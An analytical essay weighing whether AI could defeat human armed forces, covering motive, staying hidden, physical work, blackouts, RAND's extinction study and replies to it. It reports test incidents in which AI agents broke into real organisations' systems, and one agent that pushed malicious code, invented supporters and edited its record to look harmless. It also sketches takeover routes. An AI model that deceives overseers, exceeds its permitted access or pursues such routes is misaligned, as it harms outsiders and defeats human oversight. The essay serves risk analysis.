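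In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer of the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, the developer could still run tens of millions. However, each copy would be the equivalent of a remote worker, so the copies could not hold ground.

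In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a fictional scenario by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, an AI provokes a war between the United States and China, releases a biological weapon as an "equalizer", and rebuilds industry from hidden bases with human recruits. Clymer says that the scenario is not a prediction and that its details are "probably wildly off", but considers such a future "disturbingly plausible".

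Shulman argued that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch some rough ways it could happen. Patel raised a possible objection: a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong one without being able to say how. Shulman replied that people can still describe general strategies, as they can in chess, where strong players build up a better position and later turn it into captures. Such sketches also make it possible to check what the argument assumes about the AI:

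1. It wants to attack, in the sense that it has goals that lead it to do so.
2. It can prepare without anyone noticing in time.
3. It can get physical work done.
4. Its attacks reinforce one another.
5. It survives the damage to the electricity and supply chains it needs.

### Motive, and what models did in 2026

Karnofsky sets motive aside and argues that people should worry about building anything that could defeat them if it tried. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't an estimate of how likely an attack is. In 2023, Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at "one in four or one in five", which includes the chance that AI develops a motive to attempt one.

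Other people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, called such numbers wild guesses. The estimates also refer to different outcomes, from human extinction to a loss of control over society, so averaging them would mean little.

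Security tests in the summer of 2026 provide some direct evidence of how models behave. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the working systems of real organisations. The exercises required the models to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. According to TechSpot, the incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often a model would attack if it could, because most of the runs may never have offered it a real target.

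Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, and judged that the models had recklessly pursued the tasks they were set. It has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The company had earlier said that it most wanted to see models recognise a real target and stop unprompted, but that this was the exception. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that the company also warned against drawing firm conclusions from isolated incidents.

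A separate incident at AISI involved deception. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs across seven models on cyber ranges, with cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The nine were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

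In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

These incidents show that current models can attack real targets over many steps and deceive people without instructions to do so. They don't show that a model wanted power. AISI concluded that the deception served the assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish whether or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

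An AI could attack an army without hating anyone, simply because the army stood in the way of some other goal. The incidents lend this possibility a little support, because the models did harmful things while pursuing an ordinary assignment. But cheating on an exercise is far short of planning a campaign against a government, and none of the published accounts describes a model gathering power for use after its task. An OpenAI test agent also reached the working systems of the AI company Hugging Face. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, calls that "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The same could be said of most of these cases, though the agent that invented supporters for its code is harder to describe that way.

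### Preparing unnoticed

The unauthorised activity at AISI began on 25 July, and the institute's security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the test runs within an hour. The agents had therefore acted against outsiders for about three days before their operators noticed. AISI had not designed this monitoring to watch the tests in real time.

Preparing to defeat an army would presumably take much longer. If an operation had a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day, it would have a 97 per cent chance of staying hidden for three days but less than a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year (0.99³⁶⁵). A faster AI would need fewer days, although laboratory work and construction would limit how much time it could save.

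Shulman expects an AI to rely on secrecy at first because it would be most vulnerable then. Governments could easily identify large data centres and destroy them. Shulman calls the position of AI conspirators "astonishingly difficult" because people would keep testing and retraining them while they plotted, which no human rebels have faced.

Governments might see an attack and still not know who was behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, and even then the agents' motives were unknown. The exercise's designers chose that delay, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. The participants concluded that an international response would depend heavily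 on correctly identifying the attacker.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that existing AI systems could not cause people to lose control of them. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at abilities such as long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The report came out early in the year, before the summer's incidents and the release of the Astra models, so AI may have made some of that progress since.

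### Getting physical work done

An AI could hire people who did not know who was paying them. Shulman concedes that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not buy an army on a national scale, but suggests that an AI could pay people, including criminals, for particular jobs.

An AI that directs untrained laboratory staff remotely is in much the same position as the models that advised novices in the 2025 trials, where AI did not enable more of them to complete the core tasks. Experienced scientists would be a better choice, but they are more likely to work out what they are making. Capable robots would remove this difficulty and reduce the number of people who could reveal the plan.

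Shulman puts so much weight on human allies because fighting an army takes another army or something equivalent. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local peoples who resented Aztec rule made up most of the attacking force. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population during the war, so the conquest combined disease with alliances, as Shulman imagines an AI doing. But the Spaniards did not plan or control the epidemic, which killed their allies too. They also arrived with soldiers, ships and weapons, and could fight beside the people they recruited.

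Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman answered that a country falling behind might do so for fear that a rival would do it first. That is plausible for a desperate government. But the attacker would then be a state with an AI partner, and the state would have its own aims and could betray the AI.

### Whether the attacks help one another

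Shulman treats the methods as a portfolio, in which success with some can make up for failure with others. In Clymer's story they form a sequence, and an early failure could ruin everything after it. If three independent operations each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the plan works 87.5 per cent of the time when any one is enough, but only 12.5 per cent of the time when it needs all three.

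Against armed forces, the operations look more like steps in a sequence. Hacking can delay a response but cannot hold territory, and Clymer accepts that a biological weapon would not reach submarine crews or pilots in sealed shelters. Those forces could then destroy the AI's bases, so the story depends on the two strongest militaries having already used up many of their missiles on each other. Defenders could also interrupt the sequence at several points. One is infrastructure, and *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* quotes a RAND paper's optimistic assessment of protecting it, even from a superintelligence.

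Attacks can also interfere with each other. Cutting off the internet would separate copies of the AI from one another and from the people it had hired. When Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted a far better-equipped enemy, Shulman replied that an AI could suppress resistance by watching people through billions of smartphones. However, a power-grid attack that caused a long blackout would leave most of those phones without charge.

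### Surviving a blackout

The data centres that run AI draw large amounts of electricity from the grid. Their backup generators typically have fuel for a few days at most, and refuelling them takes drivers, lorries and working depots. Armies also have generators, and since 2017 the US Army has required its bases to plan to keep critical missions going for at least 14 days without outside power. If each side's backup power lasted that long, a general blackout would shut down the AI's data centres before it stopped the army's critical missions.

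A short blackout would leave the AI running but do little damage to the army. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a one-day blackout has a 5 per cent chance of crippling the army and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of surviving it, while a month-long blackout has a 50 per cent chance of crippling the army and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of surviving it. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that the army is crippled and the AI survives is 4.75 per cent for the one-day blackout and 2.5 per cent for the month-long one, so a more destructive attack need not be more useful to the AI. If the AI had its own power stations and could repair its own machines, and this raised its chance of surviving the month to 90 per cent, the combined chance would be 45 per cent.

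An AI could try to black out its enemies and spare itself, for instance by running copies in another country. That would take precise control over the effects of a very large attack, and Maschmeyer expects attackers to lose control when they try to do more damage faster. The United States also hosts much of the world's AI hardware and has the strongest armed forces, so an AI may depend on the grid it would most want to attack.

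People have also considered inflicting this kind of damage to stop a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue one. According to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025), none of them is reliable and all would do enormous collateral damage. If an AI spread around the world could survive people's attempts to cut it off, it might also survive a blackout it caused, but a few surviving copies on scattered computers could not fight a war.

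An AI needs replacement chips as well as electricity, because chips fail. These chips come from specialised factories that rely on suppliers in many countries. Shulman suggests that an AI might build a "seed", a hidden facility able to regrow industry after a war, but acknowledges that it would have to be very large or use technology far beyond today's.

Shulman argues that threats of mutual destruction may not deter an AI, because it may not care about losing individual copies. But it would still need some copies to survive, and something for them to run on. Without a seed, an AI that destroyed civilisation would also destroy itself, so a government would have some reason to doubt a threat to do so. A seed would make the threat much more believable, but an AI that had one would already have much of the industrial independence that the threat was meant to give it time to build.

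### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a RAND team examined a more extreme possibility, that AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by examining three possible causes of extinction, and did not consider whether AI would try to bring it about.

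| Possible cause | What the team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread, even for all 12,000 or more warheads |
| Disease | Could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Physically possible, but unclear how AI would bring it about | Hiding industrial production on a vast scale |

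One obstacle to extinction by disease is the size of the human population. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

The team found that an AI could not cause extinction without four things: the aim of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win people's help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. It concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer favours safety research but opposes halting AI development.

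The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes two relevant passages from the RAND report. According to one, a capable attacker might realistically use several methods together, which would reduce what each has to achieve. According to the other, if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The report therefore supports both the idea that attacks can reinforce one another and the objection that an AI attacker may not survive them.

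The study is indirect evidence about whether these attacks could defeat armed forces. The team did not study blackouts or attacks on military networks as ways to win a war, and an army can be defeated even if nearly everyone in its country survives.

### Whether taking control needs far less

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the study had used the wrong threshold. It argued that an AI that gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed, so what matters is how much force it needs to gain control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The Observatory also objects that a far more intelligent system might not limit itself to the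 three methods RAND examined.

This is a good answer to anyone who takes the RAND study as reassurance about a takeover. One reader defended the study in a comment, saying that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to extinction. That is true, but it does not refute the Observatory's main point.

The Dutch example is much less convincing as an estimate of the force an AI would need. German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days when the bombs fell, and the ratio leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the campaign. The Dutch commander-in-chief surrendered to an army that was winning and could occupy the country, while the government carried on from exile in London. Ukraine's government, whose army was still fighting, did not give in when Russia bombed its grid in the winter of 2022. An AI without forces would have to rely on coercion, which has a poor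 record even for attackers who can credibly promise to stop. The Observatory suggests that an AI could also manipulate public opinion so that people would not resist, but Shulman, who takes the danger of a takeover very seriously, told Patel that persuasion was no "magic weapon".

Shulman also described a slower route to control, in which a hostile AI waits while rival governments automate their armed forces, and the machines later stop obeying orders. This route avoids most of the difficulties with physical work and survival, because people would have built the army and kept the power on. An AI that already commanded the army would also have little need to cause a blackout or an epidemic.
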